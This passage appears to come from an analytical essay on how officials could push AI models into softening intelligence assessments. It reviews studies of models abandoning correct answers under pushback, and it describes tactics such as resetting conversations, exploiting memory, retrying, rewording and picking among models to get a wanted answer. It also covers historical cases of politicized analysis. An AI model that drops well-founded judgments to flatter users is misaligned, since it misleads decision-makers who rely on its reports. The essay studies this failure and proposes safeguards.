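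The figure for settled facts seems at first to conflict with SPINE, since both studies tested Claude Sonnet 5. The type of user probably explains some of the gap, because Yang and colleagues used fixed wording, which also reduced collapses in SPINE. The questions also differ, and a common fact from science or civics is easier to defend than a point on which the user's question already assumes the opposite. Yang and colleagues also used only three challenges, compared with 24 in SPINE.

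The result for maximum reasoning is encouraging, but it may not carry over to long arguments about facts. Claude Sonnet 5 could also reason during the SPINE conversations, though it didn't at every turn, and it still collapsed on 74 of the false presuppositions. More thought can solve a puzzle because the puzzle contains all the clues needed, but it can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have. The gang assessment falls somewhere between the two. The analyst has to combine a set of reports, as in the harder puzzles, but no combination of bribes and ignored crimes strictly proves that the government isn't giving orders.

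The two studies also disagree about emotion. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, plain repetition succeeded 15.0 percent of the time, and fallacies and emotional appeals did slightly worse. Their design gives the cleaner comparison because they assigned the tactics and kept the rest of the message identical, but one scripted sentence of despair is a weak imitation of a user who responds to what the model just said. The more important finding here is that repetition alone worked about as well as anything else they tried.

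Pressure after the model has answered can be more or less effective than pressure in the opening question, depending on the model. In a comparison by Islam and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's wrong answer 40 percent of the time when the user stated it with the question, and 51 percent when the user raised it afterward. For Grok 4.2, the rates were 37 percent and 11 percent. A model that can see its own earlier answer may hold on to it, and models evidently differ a good deal in how strongly they do so.

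### Doubting an answer and naming another

Yang and colleagues tested directional pressure, in which the user names the answer they want, giving the model a specific answer to switch to. Neutral pushback, such as "Are you sure?", expresses doubt without naming an alternative.

Pushback that names a wrong answer seems to work differently inside a model from pushback that only expresses doubt. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When the user named a wrong answer, a small group of heads early in the calculation carried that answer forward and biased what the model retrieved. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same whether the user named the answer in the opening question or in a later turn.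 When the user only said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten were the same. Some of the others appeared to suppress the model's original answer.

Disabling the heads that carried the named answer removed most of the agreement with it and left accuracy on ordinary questions largely intact. This fix for directional pressure might still leave a model vulnerable to neutral pushback. Chen and colleagues tested three small models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights), and don't know whether larger ones behave the same way.

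Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured the difference in the model's answers. He asked Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, 200 trivia questions and varied only the user's second message. The model initially answered 119 questions correctly and 81 incorrectly.

| Second message from the user | Right answers broken | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
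| Calls the answer wrong, names no other | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 |

Asking again had almost no effect. Expressing doubt without offering an alternative made the model abandon nearly as many right answers as suggesting a specific wrong one did, but the replacements followed no particular pattern. A trivia question has thousands of possible wrong answers, so doubt alone would be of little use to someone who wants a specific one.

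Many intelligence questions have far fewer possible answers than trivia questions. When an answer can be revised in only one obvious direction, even a neutrally worded objection shows what the objector wants. If an analyst judges it "very unlikely" that a government directs a gang, and the official replies "I don't think that's right," the official almost certainly wants a higher probability.

### When a challenge improves the answer

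Pushback can also lead a model to correct a mistake, which a test that counts only abandoned right answers misses. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) counted changes in both directions. He gave small open models four-option multiple-choice questions, challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model write a reply, and then read off its final choice.

The result depended on how much the model could write before choosing. With at most 96 tokens (words or word fragments), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

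Lee sums up the trade-off in a formula. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after the challenge, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The first term is the gain from corrected mistakes, and the second is the loss from abandoned right answers. For Qwen3-4B with the longer replies, *a* was 66.0 percent, *c* was 43.2 percent and *k* was 13.6 percent. Out of 1,000 questions, it corrected about 147 of its 340 initial wrong answers and abandoned about 90 of its 660 initial right answers. The net gain is 57 questions, or 5.7 points.

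Setting the change in accuracy to zero gives the break-even starting accuracy, *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is about 76 percent here. If the rates stay the same, an unsupported challenge helps a model that starts below that level and harms one that starts above it. The harm grows with starting accuracy because a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose.

The formula describes someone who challenges every answer, but officials who want a particular conclusion challenge only the answers they dislike. They accept the answers they like, so mistakes in their favor never get the second look that produced Lee's gain.

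Lee did not test whether the same rates hold for further challenges. If they did, accuracy would climb toward 76 percent and level off, because each new challenge would then make about 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right for every 100 questions. Individual answers would keep changing even though the average did not, so an official who is free to stop at any round could keep challenging until the answer changed and then stop.

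Lee tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a laptop, and challenged each answer once. Larger models and open-ended questions may give different results. He also told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. In the short-reply condition, the share of right answers it abandoned went from 7.9 to 7.3 percent, no measurable improvement. This suggests that a one-line instruction may not be enough for an agency to solve the problem.

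The same formula gives a very different result for Tran's figures. His model abandoned about 60 percent of its right answers after an empty challenge and corrected about 15 percent of its wrong ones, so the break-even accuracy is near 20 percent. The model's actual accuracy fell from 59.5 to 30 percent.

Reply length probably explains the shortage of corrections. Tran asked for short answers and didn't prompt the model to reason, and his correction rate is close to the one Lee found with short replies. The question format may also have contributed. A model that drops a wrong answer to a four-option question has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one, while on an open question it has to recall the right answer.

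None of this explains why Tran's model abandoned right answers. With short replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 8.4 percent of its right answers in Lee's study, far below the 60 percent in Tran's. The models, the questions and the wording of the challenge all differed, and neither study varied them in a way that would isolate the cause. Still, the comparison suggests that an official who demands a one-line answer after each objection leaves the model little room to find a real mistake, and may still lead it to give up a correct judgment.

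### The nearest human baseline

None of these experiments put people under the same pressure. The nearest thing to a human baseline is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which described people's past or planned actions to 11 models and measured how often the replies approved. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

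The figure may be a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. Human respondents endorsed the action in 39 percent of general requests for advice, and The Decoder reads the paper's chart as showing the models 38 to 55 percentage points higher. If so, a typical model approved in well over 80 percent of cases, whereas a ratio of 1.49 would give only about 58 percent. Cheng and colleagues also used posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of those cases.

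So models are more likely than people to approve of what someone has done. But this doesn't measure the effect of persistence, because each model replied once and nobody objected to its answer. A model that approves too easily at first might still keep its position after it has disagreed. The questions were also about personal conduct, where models may agree especially easily. The models Yang and colleagues tested gave in 77 percent of the time when pressed to endorse a personal choice, far more often than on any question with a checkable answer.

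The people in the comparison were not analysts either, and no superior was asking them for a fourth draft. A fair test would give human analysts and models the same file of reports and the same 24 objections.

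## Starting a new conversation after an unwelcome answer

An official who has argued with a model for an hour without changing its answer can start a new conversation. The model then bases its answer on the operator's instructions, any reports the agency supplies and the question, with no record of the earlier argument.

### What a reset removes

Suppose the official spent that hour disputing the judgment that a foreign government is very unlikely to direct the gang. By the end, the context contains the judgment, the model's reasons for it (no source describes an order or a payment), the official's five objections and a reply to each. It also shows that someone has already asked this question and disliked the answer.

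A new conversation erases all of that. If the next answer is "unlikely," the model has no record of its earlier estimate, so it won't explain the change. It has to work out its reasons again from the reports and may weigh them differently. Even a fourth request looks like a routine first one, and the official can retry an argument the model rebutted an hour ago, this time in better words.

The official can also misreport the earlier conversation. If the official opens a new one with "Yesterday you told me this was likely," a model without memory cannot check that. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots that store information about their users, treats a related failure as a separate kind of sycophancy. Its questions refer to plausible but false memories to test whether the model rejects or accepts them.

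Chat products offer smaller resets too. Regenerating a reply removes it from the context and has the model answer the same message again. Editing an earlier message removes everything that came after it. The user may still be able to view the old versions, but they are no longer in the model's context. If an official rewrites the same message to try six objections and the model concedes to the sixth, the conversation will show only that objection and the concession.

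### Only the official learns

The official learns from each attempt, while the model has no record of the earlier ones. Suppose the first wording gets "very unlikely," and the second, which mentions that local officials ignore the gang's crimes, gets "unlikely." The official now knows which detail changes the answer and can open the third attempt with it. Staff can also share a successful wording around the office.

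Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can't learn from these encounters on its own. A developer could train a later model on past conversations, but in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises not to do this with content from customers on its Team and Enterprise plans.

A human analyst who gets the same request a third time recognizes it, mentions it to a colleague and starts to wonder why the official keeps asking. A model can't do this after a reset, because it has no record of the earlier requests. George Carver recognized the pressure over Vietnamese troop numbers and gave way anyway, but he did so knowingly and left a cable that historians could read.

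### The pressure that a reset throws away

Starting a new conversation also erases any progress the official has made in persuading the model. In the SPINE benchmark, models kept abandoning correct answers well after the fifth turn, so an official who starts over every five turns loses the chance that later turns would change the answer.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found a similar pattern in debates. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B defended a position for ten rounds while another copy attacked it. Both could see the whole exchange, and the defender switched sides more often as the rounds went on. A new conversation would have returned the defender to its opening position, with no rebuttals to answer.

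A full reset helps an official who is searching for a favorable answer, but it loses the progress of one who has been repeatedly pressing the model to change its answer. If the model has begun to hedge by turn ten, the official does better to continue. An official can also combine the two methods by trying several openings, picking the conversation where the model's first answer is least firm, and arguing from there.

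Regenerating a reply largely avoids the trade-off. After nine rounds of complaint, the official can discard the tenth reply if it is still a refusal and ask for another, and the nine rounds stay in the context. None of the experiments described so far let the simulated user do this, so they don't show how much it would add.

### Conversations that no longer start empty

The argument so far assumes that a new conversation carries over nothing from earlier ones, which has often been untrue of commercial chatbots since 2025. OpenAI announced on April 10, 2025 that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats, and the feature began to reach free accounts that June (Willison, 2025). Anthropic extended memory to all users of its Claude chatbot in March 2026. According to Glennon's Syracuse University guide, *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*, Claude keeps a running summary of details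 such as the user's role and preferences rather than the full conversations.

The model itself still retains nothing between conversations. Separate software extracts short statements from past conversations, stores them and inserts them into the context of later ones. The simplest design inserts every stored statement about the user before the new question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as common in current assistants.

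Agents that carry out longer tasks can use the same memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude's chat and its agent product, Cowork, share one memory, so each starts with what the user told the other. If an official argued about the gang in a chat and then asked the agent to draft the assessment, the agent might begin with notes on what the official thinks.

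These notes are about the user and belong to the user's account, so under these designs they aren't available to a colleague's assistant. A human analyst, by contrast, remembers a dispute with a persistent official and can warn the office next door.

### Profiles and agreement

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such notes with real users. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile based on that history.

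| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For the first three models, a summary of the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalize mattered more than the facts about the user. Kelley and Riedl's results fit that explanation. When they gave nine models invented user descriptions without saying how to use them, the descriptions had no consistent effect on whom the models blamed in posts from the same Reddit forum.

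In other settings the descriptions did affect the replies, but in opposite directions. When users asked open questions about personal problems, the personalized reply was more accepting of the user's framing in only 27 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference. When users disputed or endorsed a position the model had just argued for, the personalized reply was more open to the user's view in 70 percent. An official's first request for an assessment is probably more like asking for advice, and the fourth more like a debate.

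*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study than Jain's, found a smaller average effect than the largest ones in Jain's. It counted agreement only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised such agreement by about seven percentage points.

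Much of the effect seems to be general agreeableness that almost any personal information triggers. In Bhattacharjee's tests, conversation from a different person also raised inappropriate agreement, while long impersonal text slightly lowered it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) classed only 5.5 percent of sycophantic cases as profile-specific, meaning that no more than a quarter of the profiles triggered sycophancy on the same question. Politics may be an exception. When Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain policy options, the explanations moved a quarter to half a point toward the student's views on a four-point scale if the model could infer those views accurately.

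PersistBench reports a median failure rate of 97.8 percent across 18 models when a user's stored beliefs were relevant to a question that should have had a neutral answer. But Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that provoke failure, and they counted a model as failing if one reply in three was sycophantic. The figure shows that memory can cause sycophancy in nearly every model they tested, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

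### What memory keeps of an argument

A memory feature could in principle protect a judgment by recording, for example, that the official has disputed it three times without new evidence. The model would then have the warning that a human analyst gets from experience. But the feature could also record that the official believes the government directs the gang, giving the model information about what the official wants to hear.

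Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested which of these happens. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, passed the conversations through three commercial memory systems, and then asked a neutral question on the subject. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer implied by the user's mistake. On moral questions with a strong public consensus, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 percent of the time when it was given the full earlier conversation and 41.2 percent when it was given only notes made by the memory system Mem0. The notes averaged 47 tokens.

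The researchers also varied how the earlier conversation had gone. The table gives the switching rates on moral questions.

| Earlier conversation | Full history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supported the mistake | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant criticized it, user held firm | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant criticized it, user conceded | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

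With Mem0, it hardly mattered whether the assistant had challenged the mistake, because the software mostly recorded what the user had said and left out the correction. Zep kept more of what the assistant had said, and its rate fell when the assistant had pushed back. All three systems registered when the user conceded, which an official who persists doesn't do.

This weakens the objection that starting a new conversation removes the pressure. On Monday, the official insists that the government runs the gang, and the model explains why the reports don't support that claim. If the software saves the claim but not the explanation, the official can ask a neutral question on Tuesday and the new conversation will still include the claim without the model's rebuttal.

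The effect was much smaller on questions of science or medicine, where GPT-5.2's switching rate rose from 1.1 percent with the full history to 3.5 percent with Mem0. Kelley and Riedl found no systematic increase from personalization on factual questions. But *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74 percent of its factual questions correctly with no memory, and between 56 and 63 percent with each of seven memory systems. Supplying the full past dialogue lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so poor note-taking can't be the only cause. *MemSyco-Bench* used a different model and memories designed to point toward a wrong answer, which may partly explain the difference between these findings.

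Xiang and colleagues also had the user ask "Are you sure?" after the answer. Accuracy fell by 10 to 28 points on average, depending on how the model received its memories, and they conclude that the question reinforces answers shaped by memory. The evidence for that is thin, because models without memory also abandon right answers when a user doubts them, and the biggest losses came on tasks where the model was supposed to use the user's preferences.

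The studies therefore support the second possibility better than the first. Memory tends to carry the user's beliefs forward, which improves the answers when those beliefs are correct. None of the experiments tested whether a model with memory notices that the same person has asked the same question four times. Models in some products might be able to notice this, since Claude can answer questions such as "what were we working on last week?", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Team and Enterprise, incognito for all*.

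### Choosing what carries over

Users of the commercial products can still start a conversation without any memory of earlier ones. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't use memory, and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* describes an equivalent for Claude. Anthropic keeps a copy of these chats for at least 30 days, but later conversations can't draw on it. Anthropic also lets users turn memory off for a single chat or agent task. An official can therefore leave memory on when it makes the model more agreeable and turn it off when an empty context seems more likely to produce the answer they want. Deleting a conversation isn't always enough to remove its influence, because a memory saved from it may remain, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*.

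An employer also has some control, since members of an Enterprise plan can enable memory only if the organization's owner allows it, according to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*. An agency that forbids memory would keep the official's beliefs out of new conversations, but it would also keep out the model's earlier judgment.

A better memory might avoid both problems. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a prose summary of about the same length that covered both sides of the conversation, the switching rate on moral questions fell from 41.0 to 12.8 percent. They don't recommend using the method in real products yet, because it has no way to reconcile new information with old summaries and would probably get worse as conversations accumulate. Telling the model to be cautious with memories also helped in some of Xiang's tests, but it made answers less personalized.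 An intelligence agency could accept that more easily than most customers could.

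## Retrying and rephrasing until the wanted answer appears

The number of new conversations an official needs to get the wanted answer depends on how much the model's answers vary from run to run. On some questions, the official won't get that answer however many conversations they start.

### The arithmetic of asking again

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt gives the wanted answer, so that an attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Then

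chance of at least one wanted answer = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose the official wants the assessment to call it "likely" that the government directs the gang, and one run in ten does so. The chance of getting that answer at least once is better than even after seven runs and 88 percent after twenty (1 − 0.9²⁰).

That calculation is too pessimistic if the 10 percent is an average over many questions. Suppose *p* is 0.2 on half of all questions and zero on the other half. The average is still 0.1, but 20 attempts succeed on 99 percent of the first half and none of the second, or 49 percent overall.

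| Attempts | Success if *p* is 0.1 on every question | Success if *p* is 0.2 on half and 0 on half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

Retrying helps only on questions where the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. An agency therefore can't judge its exposure to retries from a test that reports only an average rate for single answers. Measuring that exposure requires running each question many times.

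The official doesn't know in advance which kind of question this is, but can learn from failed attempts. In the mixed case, ten failures in a row reduce the chance that the model wavers on this question from 50 percent to about 10, and the eleventh attempt has only a 2 percent chance of success. A sensible official would then stop retrying and change the wording.

Lowering the model's temperature did little against the persistent user in SPINE. It should work better against plain retries, because most runs would then repeat the most likely answer.

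### What a selected answer is worth as evidence

Selective reporting removes most of an answer's value as evidence, even when the answer is quoted exactly. Suppose a model is asked whether a claim is true, and it answers "yes" in 80 percent of runs if the claim is true and in 10 percent if it is false. A "yes" from a single run is then eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

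Now suppose the official runs the question 20 times and passes on a "yes" if any run gives one. At least one "yes" is practically certain if the claim is true, and still 88 percent likely if it is false, by the same calculation as before. The official is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely to have a "yes" to pass on when the claim is true as when it is false.

A reader who initially gives the claim a 20 percent chance should raise that to 67 percent after a "yes" from a single run, but only to 22 percent after a "yes" picked from 20 runs. The reply has the same reasons and the same confident wording in both cases, so the reader can't tell which figure applies without knowing how many attempts there were. The official doesn't have to lie, because "I asked the model and it said yes" is true either way.

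The damage also depends on how much the model's answers vary between runs. If it always said "yes" to the same one in ten false claims and never to the others, 20 runs would give the same answer as one, and that answer would keep its 8 to 1 value. A real model probably falls somewhere between this extreme and one where errors occur independently on each run.

### Rewording changes the odds

Retrying draws again from the same set of likely answers, while rewording can change *p*. A model that answers "very unlikely" every time to one wording may answer "unlikely" every time to another.

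*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from several families on a choice between options A and B, presented in two logically equivalent wordings. Across 1,640 responses to each wording, the models picked B 4.3 percent of the time with one and 68.8 percent with the other. An official who wanted B would need about 27 tries with the less favorable wording to match the chance of getting it in one try with the other, even if every model were equally likely to pick B. But the study used only one pair of wordings, so it is better evidence of how large the effect can be than of how large it usually is.

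*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared rewording with retrying more directly. The researchers described the same risks to seven models as gains or as losses, much as one can say that a raid has a 70 percent chance of succeeding or a 30 percent chance of failing. The framing affected the advice of all seven, though by very different amounts, and the loss wording produced riskier advice on average. Answers differed much more between the two framings than between repeated runs of the same one. The average shift stayed the same when the researchers replaced their fixed templates with conversational paraphrases.

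Rephrasing a question can change a model's answer even when the model answers each version consistently. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick out important genes from the same experimental data. Each prompt gave highly stable results from run to run, but two prompts with nearly the same meaning gave different lists. An agency that tested its model only by repeating one prompt would have missed that the answer depended on the wording.

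The wording also matters when the official states the wanted answer outright. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of questions involving African languages, found that models chose an answer more often when the prompt asserted it, by 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 percentage points depending on the prompt format. In a separate test in Twi, a language of Ghana, the model Qwen3-8B picked the asserted answer in 70.8 percent of cases, but one paraphrase cut that to 4.2 percent. A new wording can therefore backfire on the official, who loses nothing and can try another.

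An official can put the conclusion into the question less openly, as a premise. *FramingQA* (2026) tested questions of this kind in law, medicine, finance and robotics. The researchers kept the facts fixed and slanted the question, put a slanted premise before a neutral question, or did both. In tests of nine open models, high accuracy on each version did not guarantee consistent answers between versions.

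A model can correctly give a different answer when a question is rephrased. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) notes that different responses to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if readers could legitimately interpret the paraphrases differently. An official can exploit such differences. If the official asks whether the government directs the gang, a careful model might answer that this is very unlikely. If the official then asks whether the model can rule it out, the model should answer no, since "very unlikely" allows a probability of up to 20 percent. The official can then accurately tell a colleague that the AI could not rule out government direction. A test for inconsistency would find no error in the model's answers.

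Researchers have tried to make models robust to framing by instructing them to ignore it, having them reason step by step, and adjusting their internal activity directly. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), these methods work only partly or only in particular settings.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that human moral judgments also shift with the phrasing of a question and the order of the cases, and that nobody has settled whether the effect is larger in models. Present evidence therefore does not justify treating sensitivity to wording as a special weakness of AI. The clearer difference between human and AI analysts is that a human who receives a reworded question has usually seen the earlier versions.

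### Manufacturing a research finding

The best measurement of what a determined searcher can achieve comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label large collections of text, for example marking each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. They then use the labels to test hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the choice of model and prompt could produce a wrong conclusion.

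One study repeated 37 labeling tasks with 18 models and five to seven plausible prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. It used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each result with the one from human labels. It set the temperature to zero, so it measures the effect of changing the prompt or the model, not the effect of retrying the same prompt.

A wrong conclusion counted as feasible if at least one combination of model and prompt produced it. When the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, at least one combination found a significant difference in 94.4 percent of cases. When there was a real difference, at least one combination failed to detect it in 98.1 percent of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3 percent. Some combination nearly always produced the correct conclusion too, so honest and dishonest researchers could both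 find support in the same set of tools. Baumann and colleagues think a reader would have almost no way to tell a manipulated analysis from a legitimate one afterward.

Allowing only the seven best-performing models helped, but it was still possible to produce a false difference in 69.7 percent of cases and to hide a real one in 68.1 percent.

Those figures also show that the attempts are not independent. The seven models wrongly found a difference about 27 percent of the time on average. If each combination of model and wording were an independent draw with that probability, almost every hypothesis would get a wrong answer from at least one of the 35 or more combinations. In fact, about three in ten got none, although a longer list of models and wordings might have produced errors on a few more. Similarly, some questions get the right answer on every retry.

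Even without any intent to cheat, picking a plausible model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion 31 percent of the time with the best models and about half the time with the smallest. Mistakes were most common when the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. Intelligence judgments also have thresholds. An estimate near 20 percent is on the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely," and a small change in wording could move it into either category.

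The comparison with intelligence analysis has limits. A statistical test reduces thousands of labels to a yes or no, so a slight bias in the labels can flip the result. An assessment of the gang rests instead on a few dozen reports and an argument that a reader can follow. The study also used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind current ones. A newer model might give someone who keeps retrying fewer wrong answers to choose from, though the gains in the study shrank as the models grew.

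### Asking several models

Baumann and colleagues imagine a cheat who can change the model as well as the prompt, and an official with several AI products can do the same. Models differ in how strongly they respond to the same nudge. In *AfriSyCo*, asserting an answer raised the rate at which models chose it by 9.2 points in the least responsive of seven models and by 47.0 points in the most responsive. An official who knows this would put a leading question to the most responsive model.

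Consulting several models is also an ordinary way to check an answer, as when a patient gets a second opinion. It becomes selective reporting when the official leaves out the models that disagreed. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts in advance and report the result from every combination they tried. An agency could adopt the same rule for assessments, but someone other than the official would need to be able to check how many combinations were tried.

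### Team B

Officials sought analysis that supported their views long before they could use software to get it. In the mid-1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the CIA and other intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. Curlee classifies the estimates from that period as a case of indirect politicization, in which the agencies faced sustained pressure to harden their judgments but received no explicit order to do so.

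The board asked for a rival analysis in August 1975, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). William Colby, the CIA director, proposed with the agency chiefs' unanimous support that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed. The Los Angeles Times (1993) connects the change of mind to that year's election, in which President Gerald Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his own party.

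The exercise used three outside teams, known together as Team B. One studied Soviet air defenses, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and a third Soviet objectives. The team on objectives first met on August 18 (CIA, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives*, 1976). Its 56-page top-secret report, the CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), is dated that December. The report came 16 months after the board's first request, and the board had needed a new CIA director to get it.

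The Senate committee considered outside review legitimate and thought the two technical teams had been useful. It criticized the team on objectives much more harshly, since its members represented only one segment of opinion. It concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. In the terms used above, the organizers had raised *p* before anyone read a document, so they needed only one panel rather than twenty.

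Details began leaking to the newspapers almost at once, and leaked several times during the exercise, against the instructions of both Bush and the board's chairman. The committee said that one article, from December 1976, was incorrect in claiming that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart described the whole affair as cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

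### The Pentagon's own reading of the reports

The Pentagon's search for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda in 2002 was faster and quieter. People usually associate it with the Office of Special Plans, a unit within the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, and Curlee cites that unit as the textbook example of cherry-picking. The policy office has always objected to this. In its *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), it insisted that the Office of Special Plans did none of the disputed work. By its account, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz gave the job to his own special assistant and two members of the policy staff in July 2002.

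The Pentagon's acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, described the sequence of events at a hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). He traced the work to a request from Wolfowitz in January 2002. On July 25, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst on loan to the policy office wrote a paper arguing for a link. A senior analyst at the agency reviewed its 26 points in August and disagreed with more than half. The staff briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld on August 8 and George Tenet, the CIA director, on August 15. Tenet called the briefing useful, but later told investigators he had only been trying to end the meeting politely.

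Analysts from both sides met on August 20 to argue over the differences. The CIA made minor changes to its report and offered to record the remaining disagreements in footnotes. The policy staff declined, saying it was not their place to footnote an intelligence product. In September they briefed the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff, and left out the objections. They also put back a slide criticizing the agencies' methods, which they had removed from the version they showed Tenet. Tenet reportedly did not learn of the White House briefing for about two years.

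Gimble found the work legal and authorized but "inappropriate," because the staff had not shown decision-makers both sides. The policy office replied that its slides were marked as drafts, that the officials in the room already knew the agencies' view, and that punishing such critiques would discourage hard questions. That defense is partly persuasive, since the critique did lead the agencies to correct their report, and a reader who knows the official position can tell when a briefing disagrees with it. But the defense doesn't explain why the staff omitted specific objections they had heard weeks earlier, which a listener would have needed to judge the 26 points.

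Three people carried out the search in less than two months, from the July paper to the White House briefing. The public investigations took far longer. Gimble's office interviewed 72 people over a year, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Intelligence Activities Relating to Iraq* (2008) came out almost six years after the briefing.

### What another attempt costs

A model seems almost free compared with Team B. The Pentagon case is closer, since a few trusted staff with access to the files produced a rival reading in weeks and kept part of it from the CIA director. But even there, officials had to find people willing to do the work, who could later be interviewed, and analysts who disagreed with the paper saw it. Wolfowitz would have needed another team and another two months for a second rival reading. A second run of a model takes only as long as the first, and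 no colleague has to hear about either run.

"No cost" is still an exaggeration. Each run uses computing time, and assessing a thick file of reports uses much more than answering a short question. An agency that runs models on its own classified machines has a limited supply. But for brief answers, computing time is clearly no obstacle. A university team collected the 13 million labels in *Large Language Model Hacking*, with each reply no longer than 20 tokens. An official who wants a one-word verdict on the gang needs perhaps a few dozen replies.

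Staff time is the larger expense if the official wants full drafts. Reading 20 of them at ten minutes each takes more than three hours. But someone looking for a single word can skip to the key judgment or have a second model sort the drafts. Rewording the request also takes some thought, but a model can supply dozens of paraphrases.

Access rules could discourage retries more than the computing or reading involved does. If officials can reach a model only through an analyst, they must ask a person for every retry, and the analyst who runs the twentieth attempt knows about the other nineteen. Searching for the wanted answer then becomes nearly as awkward as it was with human analysts. If officials have their own accounts, the agency could limit how often they may run the same question. A limit of five runs a day would stretch 20 attempts over four days, which might deter a busy official from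 repeating a question. It would do much less to prevent rewording, because an official who has already found a wording that works needs only one run.

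## Reputation, colleagues and careers

A human analyst has a reputation, colleagues and a career. These can all help the analyst hold to a judgment under pressure, but an official can also threaten them.

### What helps an analyst refuse

An analyst's name stays attached to a judgment, at least inside the agency. The few specialists on a subject read each other's work for years and may remember who softened an estimate without a reason. Colonel Hawkins was still answering questions in court about MACV's troop figures 17 years after he defended them.

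Colleagues also make a judgment harder to change. A joint assessment changes only when all the contributing offices agree, so an official who has talked one analyst into writing "unlikely" still has to persuade the others. According to Zulauf's *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, the 2004 intelligence reform act also calls on the Director of National Intelligence to make sure that agencies conduct alternative analysis, which gives somebody the job of arguing a different case.

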